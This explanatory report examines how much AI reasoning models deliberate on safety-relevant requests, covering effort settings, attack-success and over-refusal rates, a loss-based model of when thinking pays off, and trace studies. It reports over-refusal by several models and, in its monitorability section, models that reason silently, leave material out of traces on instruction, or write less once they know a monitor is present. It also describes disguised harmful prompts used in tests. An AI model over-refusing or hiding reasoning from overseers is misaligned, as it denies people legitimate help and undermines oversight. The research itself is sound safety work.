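# How Much AI Models Deliberate Before Answering Safety-Relevant Requests

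## What is a reasoning model, and what sets how long it thinks?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a chain of thought before it gives a final answer. Like every language model, it produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. The chain of thought is also called the reasoning trace, and its tokens are called thinking tokens. The industry calls writing the trace "thinking", and the usual measure of how much a model thought is the number of thinking tokens.

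Developers promote thinking mainly for mathematics, programming and other work with many steps. But people also ask the same models safety-relevant questions, where a helpful answer could contribute to harm or a refusal could leave someone without information they need. For these requests, the trace lets the model consider whether to help, as well as how.

### From prompt to trace to answer

OpenAI trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), this teaches the models to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes, and the reasoning also helps them follow the company's safety policies. Distillation is a cheaper method, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the written reasoning of a large one.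 The Chinese company DeepSeek made its small R1 models this way, using about 800,000 samples of the large R1's output.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who use the company's Claude models, gives a simple example. A user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Claude first works through three divisions to get 21, then writes a reply that explains the method. The trace of this work is separate from the reply, but Claude draws on it because it is part of the text that comes before the reply.

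An ordinary chat model does not produce a reasoning trace before it answers. Its first tokens are the start of what the user reads, so it must begin to refuse or comply with its opening words. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) cites earlier research finding that, as a result, safety training in chat models mostly changes the first few tokens of the response, which makes the protection shallow. A reasoning model could decide between refusing and complying at the end of the prompt, anywhere in the trace, or in the transition from the trace to the answer.

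Users of the leading commercial models never see the raw trace. Anthropic shows at most a summary written by a different model, and its newer models show programmers nothing unless they request it. OpenAI also hides the reasoning text, and Google offers summaries for its Gemini models. All three report the number of thinking tokens because they charge for them. OpenAI puts the range at a few hundred to tens of thousands per response, depending on the problem. An outside researcher can therefore measure how long a commercial model thought about a risky request, but can learn what the thinking was about only from a summary, if one is available. Much of the research on the content of traces therefore uses open models, whose full traces anyone can generate and read.

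### What sets the length

Unless something interrupts it, a reasoning model stops thinking when it produces a token that marks the end of its reasoning trace. Training shapes how likely the model is to produce that token after any given stretch of reasoning. This learned stopping point operates alongside any other controls a product offers. It shows most clearly at Claude's highest setting, "max", where Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes thinking as having no constraint on its length, but the trace still ends, usually because the model ends it.

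Blunter controls turn thinking off or limit it to a set number of tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts a "thinking budget" from 0 to 24,576 tokens, and a budget of 0 turns thinking off. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro needs a budget of at least 128. Google warns that a model may overshoot or undershoot its budget. Anthropic's older models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, also take a token budget, but its newer ones reject any request that contains one.

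The strongest models are also losing the option to turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, a guide to that model family, still lists "none" as a permitted amount of reasoning, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra returns an error if a programmer requests it. Thinking can't be disabled on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5 either. Whether thinking can be turned off can also depend on how someone accesses the model. Programmers can turn it off on the small Claude Haiku 5.5, but people using that model in the Claude app can't.

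Every model still has a strict limit on total output, which covers both the trace and the answer. This limit is a poor way to control how long a model thinks, because a response that reaches it breaks off. OpenAI warns that this can happen before any visible text appears, so the customer pays for reasoning and gets no answer. It suggests that new users leave room for at least 25,000 tokens.

Most current products instead use an effort level, a setting that asks for more or less reasoning without fixing an amount. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from "low" to "max", and calls the setting a behavioural signal rather than a strict budget. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* similarly describes thinking levels as relative guidelines. For Claude, the software writes the chosen level into the prompt, so its effect depends on how the model was trained to respond to it. The table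 gives the settings that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google document for several models.

| Model | Settings | Default | Can programmers turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-5.6 | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes, with "none" |
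| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium | No off setting |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 to 24,576 tokens | model adjusts the amount | Yes, with 0 |

The same effort level can produce different amounts of thinking in different models, as "medium" does in Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 because Anthropic recalibrated the levels between them. In Claude, the setting also affects the whole response, including how many actions the model takes with software tools, so a researcher who raises the effort and sees fewer harmful answers cannot assume that longer thinking caused the drop.

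In adaptive modes, the model also determines whether to think at all. Anthropic introduced this for Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes Claude as calibrating its depth of reasoning to the task. The mode is standard on Anthropic's newest models. In the same conversation, the model may answer a plain factual question immediately, with no trace, and produce a long trace for a hard debugging problem. The effort setting changes how readily the model thinks, but Anthropic states that no level guarantees thinking on every request. Asking the model to think hard makes a trace more likely. Asking it to answer directly is a less dependable way to prevent one, and in Anthropic's tests this did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

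OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached a similar result with separate parts. A program called a router sent each message either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI listed what the router looked at: the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". (OpenAI later used routing for sensitive conversations as well.)

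All three companies say that thinking depends on complexity. Anthropic refers to the complexity of the input, Google to the complexity of the request, and OpenAI to using fewer tokens for simpler tasks. But a simple request can still be risky. Google's guidance gives fact retrieval as an example of work for which thinking could be off, and "What is the highest safe dose of this medicine?" is a request for a fact. It may take one line to answer and still deserve some thought about who might be asking. A model that judges only difficulty would probably think little about it, though training could teach a model to treat doubtful requests as hard ones.

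### Two ways to get the decision wrong

A model can err by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests it complies with, and the over-refusal rate (ORR) is the share of harmless requests it refuses. Lower is better for both. Instead of the ASR, developers often publish the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for Claude Opus 4, which correspond to ASRs of roughly 1.2% and 2.7%.

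It is easy to bring either the ORR or the ASR to zero if the other doesn't matter. Suppose that 100 people ask a model about doses of a common painkiller. Ninety have ordinary reasons: a parent with a feverish child, a nurse checking a chart, a novelist. The other ten intend to hurt themselves or someone else. A model that answers everybody has an ORR of zero and an ASR of 100%, while a model that refuses everybody has an ORR of 100% and an ASR of zero. Suppose instead that the model refuses only people who ask how much would be dangerous. Eight of the ten ask this, but so do 18 of the ninety, because worried parents and nurses need to know it too. The ASR and the ORR are then both 20%. If the model also refuses anyone who asks about taking more than the label allows, it will catch one or both of the remaining two, but it will also refuse more patients whose pain has not gone away.

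The trade-off arises because the two groups send similar messages. If the model relies on the same clues, refusing more or less often reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, it has to tell the groups apart better, for instance by noticing that an earlier message gave a child's weight or expressed despair. The main reason to expect deliberation to improve safety decisions is that extra reasoning might find more such clues in the same conversation. But it might also just make the model stricter or more lenient. A test that reports only ASR cannot show whether a model has become better at telling the groups apart or only more cautious. Measures such as safety calibration, which subtracts the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones, are designed to show the difference.

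Models that refuse harmful requests more reliably also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary, notes that Claude Opus 4.5 responded safely to 99.78% of harmful requests but refused 0.23% of harmless ones, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1. But Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests while having one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

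Both rates are also based on a choice between helping and refusing, but a sensible pharmacist might do something in between, such as stating the maximum dose on the label, explaining the signs of an overdose, and saying whom to call, without going further. OpenAI argues that a binary choice works especially badly for "dual-use" subjects such as biology, where a general answer can be safe but a detailed one would give real help to someone with bad intentions. It therefore trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that its safety policy allows, a method it calls safe-completions. A model trained this way has to consider how much to say as part of its deliberation.

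### What "deliberating more" can mean

The phrase covers three things: a longer trace, a trace with a larger share of safety reasoning, and reasoning that changes the outcome. Safety reasoning is the part of the trace that weighs whether and how to help, rather than how to solve the task.

The painkiller question shows how much these can differ. One model might write 2,000 tokens converting a dose from milligrams per kilogram and checking the arithmetic twice, without considering who is asking or doing any other safety reasoning. Another might write 80 tokens, most of them about whether the user seems to be in distress. A third might discuss the risk at length and then give the same answer it would have given without that discussion.

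Measuring the length of a model's reasoning takes only a token count, which even the commercial services supply. To find the share that concerns safety, someone has to read the reasoning trace and classify its sentences. Showing that the reasoning changed the outcome takes an experiment in which the researcher alters or replaces the trace and checks whether the answer changes.

Yamaguchi and colleagues ran such an experiment on four open models. They gathered 1,946 prompts, some plainly harmful and some borderline, and had each model write five separate reasoning traces for every prompt. They then drew five answers from each trace, and an automatic grader scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. They compared how much the scores varied across all the answers to a prompt with how much they varied among answers that shared a trace. If the prompt alone determined whether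 the model complied, the two amounts would be about equal. If one trace always led to refusal and another always to compliance, the scores would vary widely across the prompt's answers but not at all within either trace.

Fixing the trace substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that learned to reason over written safety rules through deliberative alignment, the average standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the trace almost entirely determined the answer. Some prompts drew a refusal whichever trace the model wrote. For those prompts, the comparison cannot distinguish between a model that had settled on refusal before it began to think and one that reasoned its way there each time. For prompts whose outcome did vary, the trace clearly matters. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of length, because replacing one trace with another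 changes its wording, argument and number of tokens all at once.

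## How much thinking does a request warrant, and how can that be measured?

Thinking takes time and money, so it is worth doing only when it might change the response. AI researchers call the problem of choosing how long to think metareasoning, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the standard theory of it around 1990. In their account, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's eventual choice of action, minus the loss from delay. The agent should keep thinking while that value is above zero, and then act.

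When a request may be harmful, the model's basic choice is between helping and refusing. Thinking improves that choice by as much as it lowers the expected loss, which is the severity of each possible mistake multiplied by its probability, added up over all the possible mistakes.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that helping someone who intends harm is a loss of 20, refusing someone harmless is a loss of 1, and correct decisions have no loss. A model estimates a 5% chance that the person making a request intends harm. If it responds at once, helping has an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1, and refusing has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Refusing is slightly better, even though it turns away 19 harmless people for every one who intends harm.

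Suppose further thought gives a verdict that is right 90% of the time, for harmful and harmless requests alike. A model that follows the verdict wrongly helps in 0.5% of cases, which adds 0.1 to the expected loss, and wrongly refuses in 9.5%, which adds 0.095. The total expected loss is 0.195, which is 0.755 lower than without further thought.

If the chance of harm starts at 99%, the same thought doesn't change the decision. A verdict of "harmless" would lower the chance only to about 92%, because at that starting point most "harmless" verdicts are mistakes about harmful requests, so the model should refuse either way. If the chance starts at 0.01%, a verdict of "harmful" raises it only to about 0.09%, and the model should help either way.

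| Chance of harm | Best immediate response | Expected loss without thinking | Expected loss after thinking | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Help | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 1% | Help | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.081 |
| 5% | Refuse | 0.95 | 0.195 | 0.755 |
| 20% | Refuse | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 99% | Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

With these losses, helping and refusing are equally good when the chance of harm is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, and thinking helps most at that point. It has some benefit when the chance is between about 0.6% and 31%. If wrongly helping carries a loss of 1,000 instead of 20, as it might for a question about dangerous pathogens, the range falls to roughly 0.01% to 0.9%. When the possible harm is that serious, the requests that deserve thought are ones that look almost entirely innocent.

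The calculation so far has ignored any loss from delay. In an ordinary chat, a few seconds might add a loss of 0.01, which is tiny compared with the 0.755 reduction from thinking first. But suppose a parent writes that a toddler has just swallowed some tablets and asks how many would be dangerous. Delay and a wrong refusal are both much more harmful here. If refusing a real parent carries a loss of 5 and the chance of harm is still 5%, an immediate refusal has an expected loss of 4.75, compared with 1 for immediate help. Thinking first would lower the expected loss to 0.575, before counting the delay. If the delay adds more than the difference of 0.425, the model should help at once. It can also begin with advice that is safe whoever is asking, such as to call poison control, which takes very little thought.

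The same arithmetic can be used to decide when to stop checking. With the original loss values, a first verdict of "harmless" lowers the chance of harm from 5% to about 0.6%. A second, independent check of the same quality would cut the expected loss only from 0.116 to 0.111, so almost any delay would outweigh the benefit. If the first verdict is "harmful", the chance of harm rises to 32%. One more check can't change the response, because a "harmless" verdict would only bring the chance back to 5%, where refusing is still slightly better. But if two more checks both came back "harmless", the model should help, and that possibility cuts the expected loss from 0.68 to 0.19. An agent that looks only one step ahead would therefore stop too soon. Russell and Wefald accepted errors of this kind in their practical methods, because working out the value of every possible sequence of thoughts would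 itself take too long.

A real model rereading the same conversation is likely to repeat its earlier mistakes, so its second check would be worth less than an independent one. The model also has no access to its own accuracy rate or the true chance of harm. Outside observers can still use the calculation as a standard for judging a model's thinking, without assuming that the model performs it.

### Overthinking and underthinking

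A model underthinks when it stops even though further reasoning would have improved its decision enough to justify the extra reasoning. It overthinks when it continues after reasoning has stopped improving the decision or has started making it worse. Most research on underthinking and overthinking has used mathematics, logic and factual questions, where a grader can check the answer.

Researchers commonly define overthinking by token count. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more text a model generates with thinking on, using questions it already answers correctly with thinking off. Other researchers find the point in the trace where the correct answer first appears and treat everything after it as overthinking. Both methods have the drawback of relying on hindsight. The first correct answer is still unverified when it appears, so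 a quick check may be sensible even if it finds no mistake.

Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed a second definition: overthinking starts when the marginal return on further thought drops below a chosen threshold. This is close to Russell and Wefald's rule, but uses the threshold instead of the loss from delay. To apply the definition, they split traces into "sub-thoughts", each of which arrives at an answer, and tracked how the answers changed. In a pattern they call Explorer, the model may find the correct answer early and then keep trying alternatives. They concluded that excessive checking and exploration were the main causes of overthinking.

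Across 14 models, they found that thinking made responses to simple questions five to twenty times longer with little or no gain in accuracy. They argued that thinking helps only in a narrow middle range, because easy tasks don't need it and very hard ones are beyond the model anyway. The worked example has a similar middle range, but of uncertainty about harm rather than difficulty. Their figures support the claim about easy tasks better than the one about hard tasks. On date calculations, thinking raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, by about 2 points at the second of five difficulty levels, 20 at the third and 37 at the fifth. The gain was largest on the hardest questions, even though the model still got more than half of them wrong.

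*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures both errors with one benchmark. Its easy half contains 1,327 general questions from 72 subjects and 133 simple mathematics problems. A typical question asks for the length in centimetres of a steel rod that is 1 metre long. A language model wrote the general questions and answers, and the researchers kept a question only if all eight test responses agreed with its answer. The hard half contains 550 puzzles of 11 types and 60 competition mathematics problems. The researchers chose these by looking for tasks on which a very small model with thinking on scored over 10 percentage points higher than a model more than a hundred times its size with thinking off.

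On the hard half, the score is accuracy. On the easy half, a correct answer starts at one point and loses 0.001 points for each thinking token, reaching zero at 1,000 tokens. A correct answer that took 400 tokens therefore earns 0.6 points. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two halves' scores, which stays close to the lower one.

| Model | Thinking | Average thinking tokens, easy half | Score, easy half | Accuracy, hard half | Overall |
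|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | On | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | On | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | On | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Off | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |

OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 33 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, but no model did well on both the easy and hard halves of the test. On the easy questions, more than 1,600 tokens of thinking raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy only from 96.9% to 98.3%, but on the hard ones thinking almost tripled it. The model's overall score is still higher with thinking off, largely because the cutoff was set at 1,000 tokens, though a user who didn't mind waiting would prefer thinking on. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried to improve the balance by changing the rewards in training, routing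 questions between modes and prompting, but these methods often improved results on one half and worsened them on the other.

### What carries over to safety

The token-based definition works when it is obvious whether to help. If a model with thinking off refuses a plain request for help with a poisoning and answers a question about boiling eggs, then deliberating at length about whether to help with either is overthinking in the ordinary sense.

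Unclear requests are harder to grade because people may not agree on the right answer. *OptimalThinkingBench* discards any question that produces disagreement, and a filter like that would remove the requests for which deliberation matters most. A test designer can instead write a policy and grade against it, but the test then measures agreement with that policy, and another company with different rules could grade the same response as a mistake.

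Sometimes the deciding fact isn't in the conversation. In the painkiller example, 26 people ask how much would be dangerous, and eight of them intend harm. If all 26 send the same words and nothing else, no amount of reasoning can tell them apart, and no verdict can be right 90% of the time. Asking a question in return may then help more than thinking longer.

The definition based on marginal return carries over better, since expected loss can replace accuracy and unclear cases can have intermediate probabilities. It requires assigning a loss to each kind of mistake. It can also cover responses between helping and refusing. Suppose a partial answer, with the maximum dose and the signs of an overdose, has a loss of 2 if the user intends harm and 0.2 if not. At a 5% chance of harm, giving this answer immediately has an expected loss of 0.29. Thinking could still lower that to 0.195, but this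 is a reduction of only 0.095, compared with 0.755 without the partial answer. A good partial answer therefore removes much of the need to guess who is asking, and the thinking still worth doing is mostly about what to include.

No one can observe how much further thought would have helped with a single unclear request. Researchers instead have to vary how much a model thinks across many requests and compare the average results, so they need to measure both the thinking and the model's decisions.

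### Counting and classifying the thinking

The number of thinking tokens is only a loose guide to how much thought a request needed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes research in which reasoning length rose with problem difficulty and then fell, although the models had plenty of tokens left. Other work in the survey found that length often depended on how closely a problem resembled the training data rather than on how much computation it required. If this holds for safety-relevant requests, a model may reason briefly about a dangerous request because it saw many like it in training, and at length about a harmless one because the wording is unusual.

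The share of the trace that is about safety is a more specific measure, but it can mislead on its own. An 80-token trace with 60 tokens about safety has a share of 75%, while a 2,000-token trace with 200 about safety has a share of only 10%, despite containing more than three times as much safety reasoning. The share may be low because the task, such as coding, needs a lot of other reasoning. Reporting both the share and the amount is better.

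Classifying a whole trace is simpler than classifying each sentence. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), an anonymous paper, sorts traces into three groups. In "deliberative" traces, the model treats the choice between complying and refusing as open and reasons through the tension. In "assessment" traces, it evaluates the request but treats the decision as straightforward. "Minimal" traces contain little or no safety reasoning. As a check, three language models labelled 150 traces, with only moderate agreement (0.48 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They disagreed mostly over whether a trace was deliberative or assessment, which is a problem because that distinction is meant to show whether the model weighed its decision or just stated it.

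### Scoring the decisions

Safety calibration, or Cal, leaves the trace aside and scores what the model did:

Cal = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

The first rate is 1 − ASR and the second is the ORR, so Cal also equals 1 − ASR − ORR. The anonymous paper adapted Cal from Youden's J, a 1950 statistic for judging diagnostic tests. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses every request scores 0, as does one that refuses none. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's o4-mini refused 96% of harmful requests but also 49% of harmless ones, so its Cal was 0.96 − 0.49 = 0.47.

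Cal gives the two error rates equal weight: one percentage point more of either lowers the score by 0.01. This has a practical advantage. Each rate is a share of its own group, so Cal doesn't depend on how many harmful and harmless requests a test happens to include, and nobody has to agree on what each mistake costs. But a company choosing a model for real users should care about both. Its expected loss per request is:

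(share of harmful requests × cost of wrongly helping × ASR) + (share of harmless requests × cost of wrongly refusing × ORR)

Cal ranks models in the same order as this formula only when the multipliers on ASR and ORR are equal. If wrongly helping does 20 times as much damage as wrongly refusing, they are equal when 1 in 21 requests is harmful. If only 1 in 1,000 is harmful, as might be the case for a homework helper, a one-point rise in ORR adds about 50 times as much total damage as a one-point rise in ASR. If 5% of requests are harmful and wrongly helping does 1,000 times as much damage as wrongly refusing, a point of ASR adds about 50 times as much as a point of ORR.

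Suppose another model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Its Cal is 0.70, well above o4-mini's 0.47. If 5% of requests are harmful, and the loss is 20 for wrongly helping and 1 for wrongly refusing, the other model's expected loss per request is also lower, at about 0.30 against 0.51. But if the loss for wrongly helping is 1,000, the other model's expected loss is about 10.1 and o4-mini's is about 2.5. A reader with only the Cal scores would then choose the wrong model. Publishing ASR and ORR alongside Cal avoids this, because readers can calculate the expected loss using their own values for each error.

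The results also depend on which requests are tested. For each run, the anonymous paper used 100 openly harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones that resemble harmful requests on the surface. o4-mini's over-refusal rate of 49% applies to those harmless lookalikes, not to ordinary questions. The paper acknowledges that its prompts leave out the ambiguous cases in between. Partial answers, such as heavy warnings followed by some help, are also hard to score because each response has to count as either a refusal or compliance. The three models that judged the responses disagreed on 26% to 31% of a sample, but leaving out the disputed responses changed Cal by only 0.015 on average, so the scores are fairly stable.

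### Reasoning that never reaches the trace

Measuring deliberation by reading the trace or counting its length relies on the model writing down the reasoning that matters. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides this assumption into legibility, which is whether a person can follow the trace, and coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. A legible trace can still omit the step that determined the answer. The paper's proposed test of coverage uses challenging tasks that the model solves, so a good result is little evidence of coverage for decisions easy enough to make without writing anything.

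Models are becoming able to do more without writing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported weakening in several of the properties that let an overseer follow what a model is doing. In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

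One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve with no written working. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes at most for earlier models. Deciding whether to answer a question about medicine doses probably takes less reasoning than that, but it is a different kind of task, so the result doesn't prove that models weigh risks silently. It does mean that a short trace, or one that doesn't mention safety, is weak evidence that a model gave the risk no thought.

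*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models become more capable without a written chain of thought as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and developers try to lower it in the first stage of training, so this ability grows with ordinary progress. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presented further evidence for this link and called on all the leading companies to publish their figures.

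Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a model's architecture have a similar effect. A looped model, for instance, passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing each token, so it can compute more without writing more. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares two such models at different numbers of loops. When the number of loops doubled from four to eight, the amount of written text stayed about the same on most of the eight tasks, so a token count would not have shown the extra computation.

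The reasoning a model writes can also depend on its instructions and on whether it is being monitored. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can make models better at controlling the content of their reasoning traces on request. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found recent models better than older ones at leaving out material when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures for how often models leave out material in normal use. The same news report describes an OpenAI test in which AI agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that a monitor was present. Researchers who tell a model that they are studying its safety reasoning could therefore change the length they want to measure.

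ASR, ORR and Cal avoid these problems because they depend only on the response. Resampling tests, like the one by Yamaguchi and colleagues, can show whether the written trace affects that response. Comparing the same model with thinking on and off doesn't isolate the effect of all deliberation, because turning thinking off removes only the written part. If the two modes make equally good decisions, deliberation may not help with those requests, or the model may have done enough of it in both modes without writing it out.

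## Do models think harder about requests that are riskier or less clear?

Reasoning models often write longer traces for complicated requests, but most of the extra text is about the task. Safety reasoning depends more on how obvious the danger is. Models usually consider the risk when a request is plainly harmful, but much less reliably when the user disguises the harm, mentions it in passing or leaves the model to infer it. Much of the evidence comes from small open models.

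### Complicated requests and severe ones

*RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the safety reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, before any special training. Some of the harmful prompts came from StrataSword, a test set graded by how much reasoning it takes to recognise the harm. Level 1 prompts state the harmful request openly, level 2 prompts make it indirectly, for instance through a hypothetical scenario, and level 3 prompts hide it in a complex task such as completing code. The researchers also used harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, with and without added disguises.

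| Prompts | Average thinking tokens | Safety share when the model refused | Safety share when it complied | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrataSword level 1 | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| StrataSword level 2 | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| StrataSword level 3 | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |
| SORRY-Bench, plain | 596 | 36.8% | 17.6% | 34% |
| SORRY-Bench, disguised | 743 | 27.9% | 15.7% | 50% |

From level 1 to level 3, the average trace almost tripled in length, but the share of the trace devoted to safety reasoning fell by more than half, and the model complied far more often. At every level, this share was larger in traces that ended in refusal than in those that ended in compliance.

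Safety reasoning can take up a smaller share of a trace without getting shorter. If the two kinds of trace were about equally long, the average trace had roughly 195 tokens of safety reasoning at level 1, 239 at level 2 and 155 at level 3. The rest of the trace grew from about 176 tokens at level 1 to 941 at level 3. The model therefore spent nearly all its extra thinking on the task, even though the harm was harder to spot and a second look was more useful.

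Complexity is different from severity, since a request for help with a mass poisoning can be one line long. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, graded 1,128 harmful requests by severity rather than complexity and tested 19 reasoning models on them. A language model split each reasoning trace into short passages and labelled them, agreeing with human annotators 89% of the time. The researchers then calculated the share of tokens in passages where the reasoning model flagged a violation or turned towards a safe alternative.

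That share rose with severity. The answers to the most severe requests were also harder to act on, although more of them fell into the highest category of risky content. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average share across all requests was 52%, close to what Wei and colleagues found at level 1 with a different method. The two studies are compatible because severe requests in plain words prompt more safety reasoning, while disguising a request reduces that reasoning's share.

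Comparing harmful and harmless versions of the same task removes most of the effect of complexity. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using AgentHarm, a set of paired tasks for AI agents that differ only in intent. Before any special training, Qwen3-4B averaged 593 tokens of ordinary thinking per turn on the harmful tasks and 726 on the harmless ones. The model refused 86% of the harmful tasks, and a refusal needs less planning, which probably explains the shorter thinking. But it also wrote 88 tokens in a separate block for safety checks on the harmful tasks, compared with 15 on the harmless ones. Counting only ordinary thinking would miss these longer safety checks and suggest that the model deliberated less about the harmful tasks. The instructions mentioned the optional block, so the model might write less about safety without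 that reminder.

### Would more safety reasoning have helped?

Wei and colleagues argue that a model needs more safety reasoning as a prompt becomes more complex, and they support this with a simplified mathematical model. It treats a prompt as the average of one harmful idea and *k* harmless ones that disguise it. On its own, the harmful idea produces a refusal signal of strength δ, which is just enough for a refusal. Averaging dilutes the signal to δ/(*k* + 1). Each step of safety reasoning that identifies the harmful idea adds η(1 − δ)/(*k* + 1), where η is how strongly a step affects the answer. The signal returns to δ only if the number of steps, *t*, is large enough:

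*t* ≥ *k*δ / (η(1 − δ))

If δ and η are both 0.5, the model needs two steps for each disguising idea, so a prompt with ten of them needs 20 steps.

The result depends on the assumption that every safety step finds the harmful idea and pushes towards refusal. In practice, a model can reason about safety at length and wrongly conclude that a request is fine. The mathematics also covers only harmful prompts. On a harmless prompt, the same steps would cause over-refusal.

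The measurements on Qwen3-1.7B are consistent with the argument, but they don't show that adding safety reasoning to a failed trace would have changed the outcome. When a model recognises the harm, that recognition causes it both to write about safety and to refuse, so extra sentences about safety would do little for a model that had missed the harm. A model that decides to comply also has to work out its answer, which lengthens the trace and lowers the share of it spent on safety, even if the amount of safety reasoning stays the same.

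The counting method adds to the problem. Wei and colleagues split each trace into sentences and counted a sentence as safety reasoning if it contained any keyword on a list. The list includes "cannot", "can't" and "refrain", which a model is likely to write once it has decided to refuse. Some of the difference between refusals and failures may therefore come from sentences that announce the decision rather than reason about it. The method also matches parts of words, so "pharmacy" counts because it contains "harm", and "whatever" because it contains "hate". The researchers considered the method accurate enough for their purpose.

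The rise in attack success rate with trace length needs the same caution. *MM-MoralBench* (2024), a test of moral judgement for models that read images, found that in every task, models thought longer on the items they got wrong than on those they got right. The survey by Hu and colleagues describes the same pattern in wider research on reasoning. Long thinking may cause some of these mistakes, but hard questions could also produce both long traces and wrong answers.

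A stronger test would add or remove safety reasoning at random while keeping the prompt and the model the same. Wei and colleagues instead trained models to match their safety reasoning to a prompt's complexity, and that training can change much about a model besides how much it writes. Their initial measurements also come from one 1.7-billion-parameter model, so larger models may allocate their thinking differently.

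### Traces that weigh both sides

The content of safety reasoning may matter more than its amount. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* sorted 2,844 traces into its three categories. The traces came from reasoning models responding to its harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes. The table shows how often each kind of trace led to the right decision, and the Cal calculated from the two accuracy rates.

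| Type of trace | Share of traces | Right on harmful prompts | Right on harmless prompts | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative: weighs both sides | 61% | 81% | 81% | 0.62 |
| Assessment: treats the decision as obvious | 18% | 61% | 97% | 0.58 |
| Minimal: little or no safety reasoning | 21% | 59% | 89% | 0.48 |

The paper calls assessment traces a red flag because the models complied with 39% of the harmful prompts after producing them, but the Cal for deliberative traces is only slightly higher. The difference is mostly that models were stricter after weighing both sides, refusing more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. If 5% of requests are harmful and wrongly helping is 20 times as bad as wrongly refusing, the expected losses are similar, at about 0.37 for deliberative traces and 0.42 for assessment traces. If wrongly helping is 1,000 times as bad, the loss for deliberative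 traces is about half that for assessment traces.

The gap between deliberative and assessment traces remained when the paper compared them on the same 297 prompts. Deliberative traces were right on 82.6% of the harmful prompts and 79.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 59.3% and 96.5% for assessment traces. Differences in prompt difficulty therefore can't explain the gap, but differences between models still could, because the two kinds of trace for each prompt came from different models.

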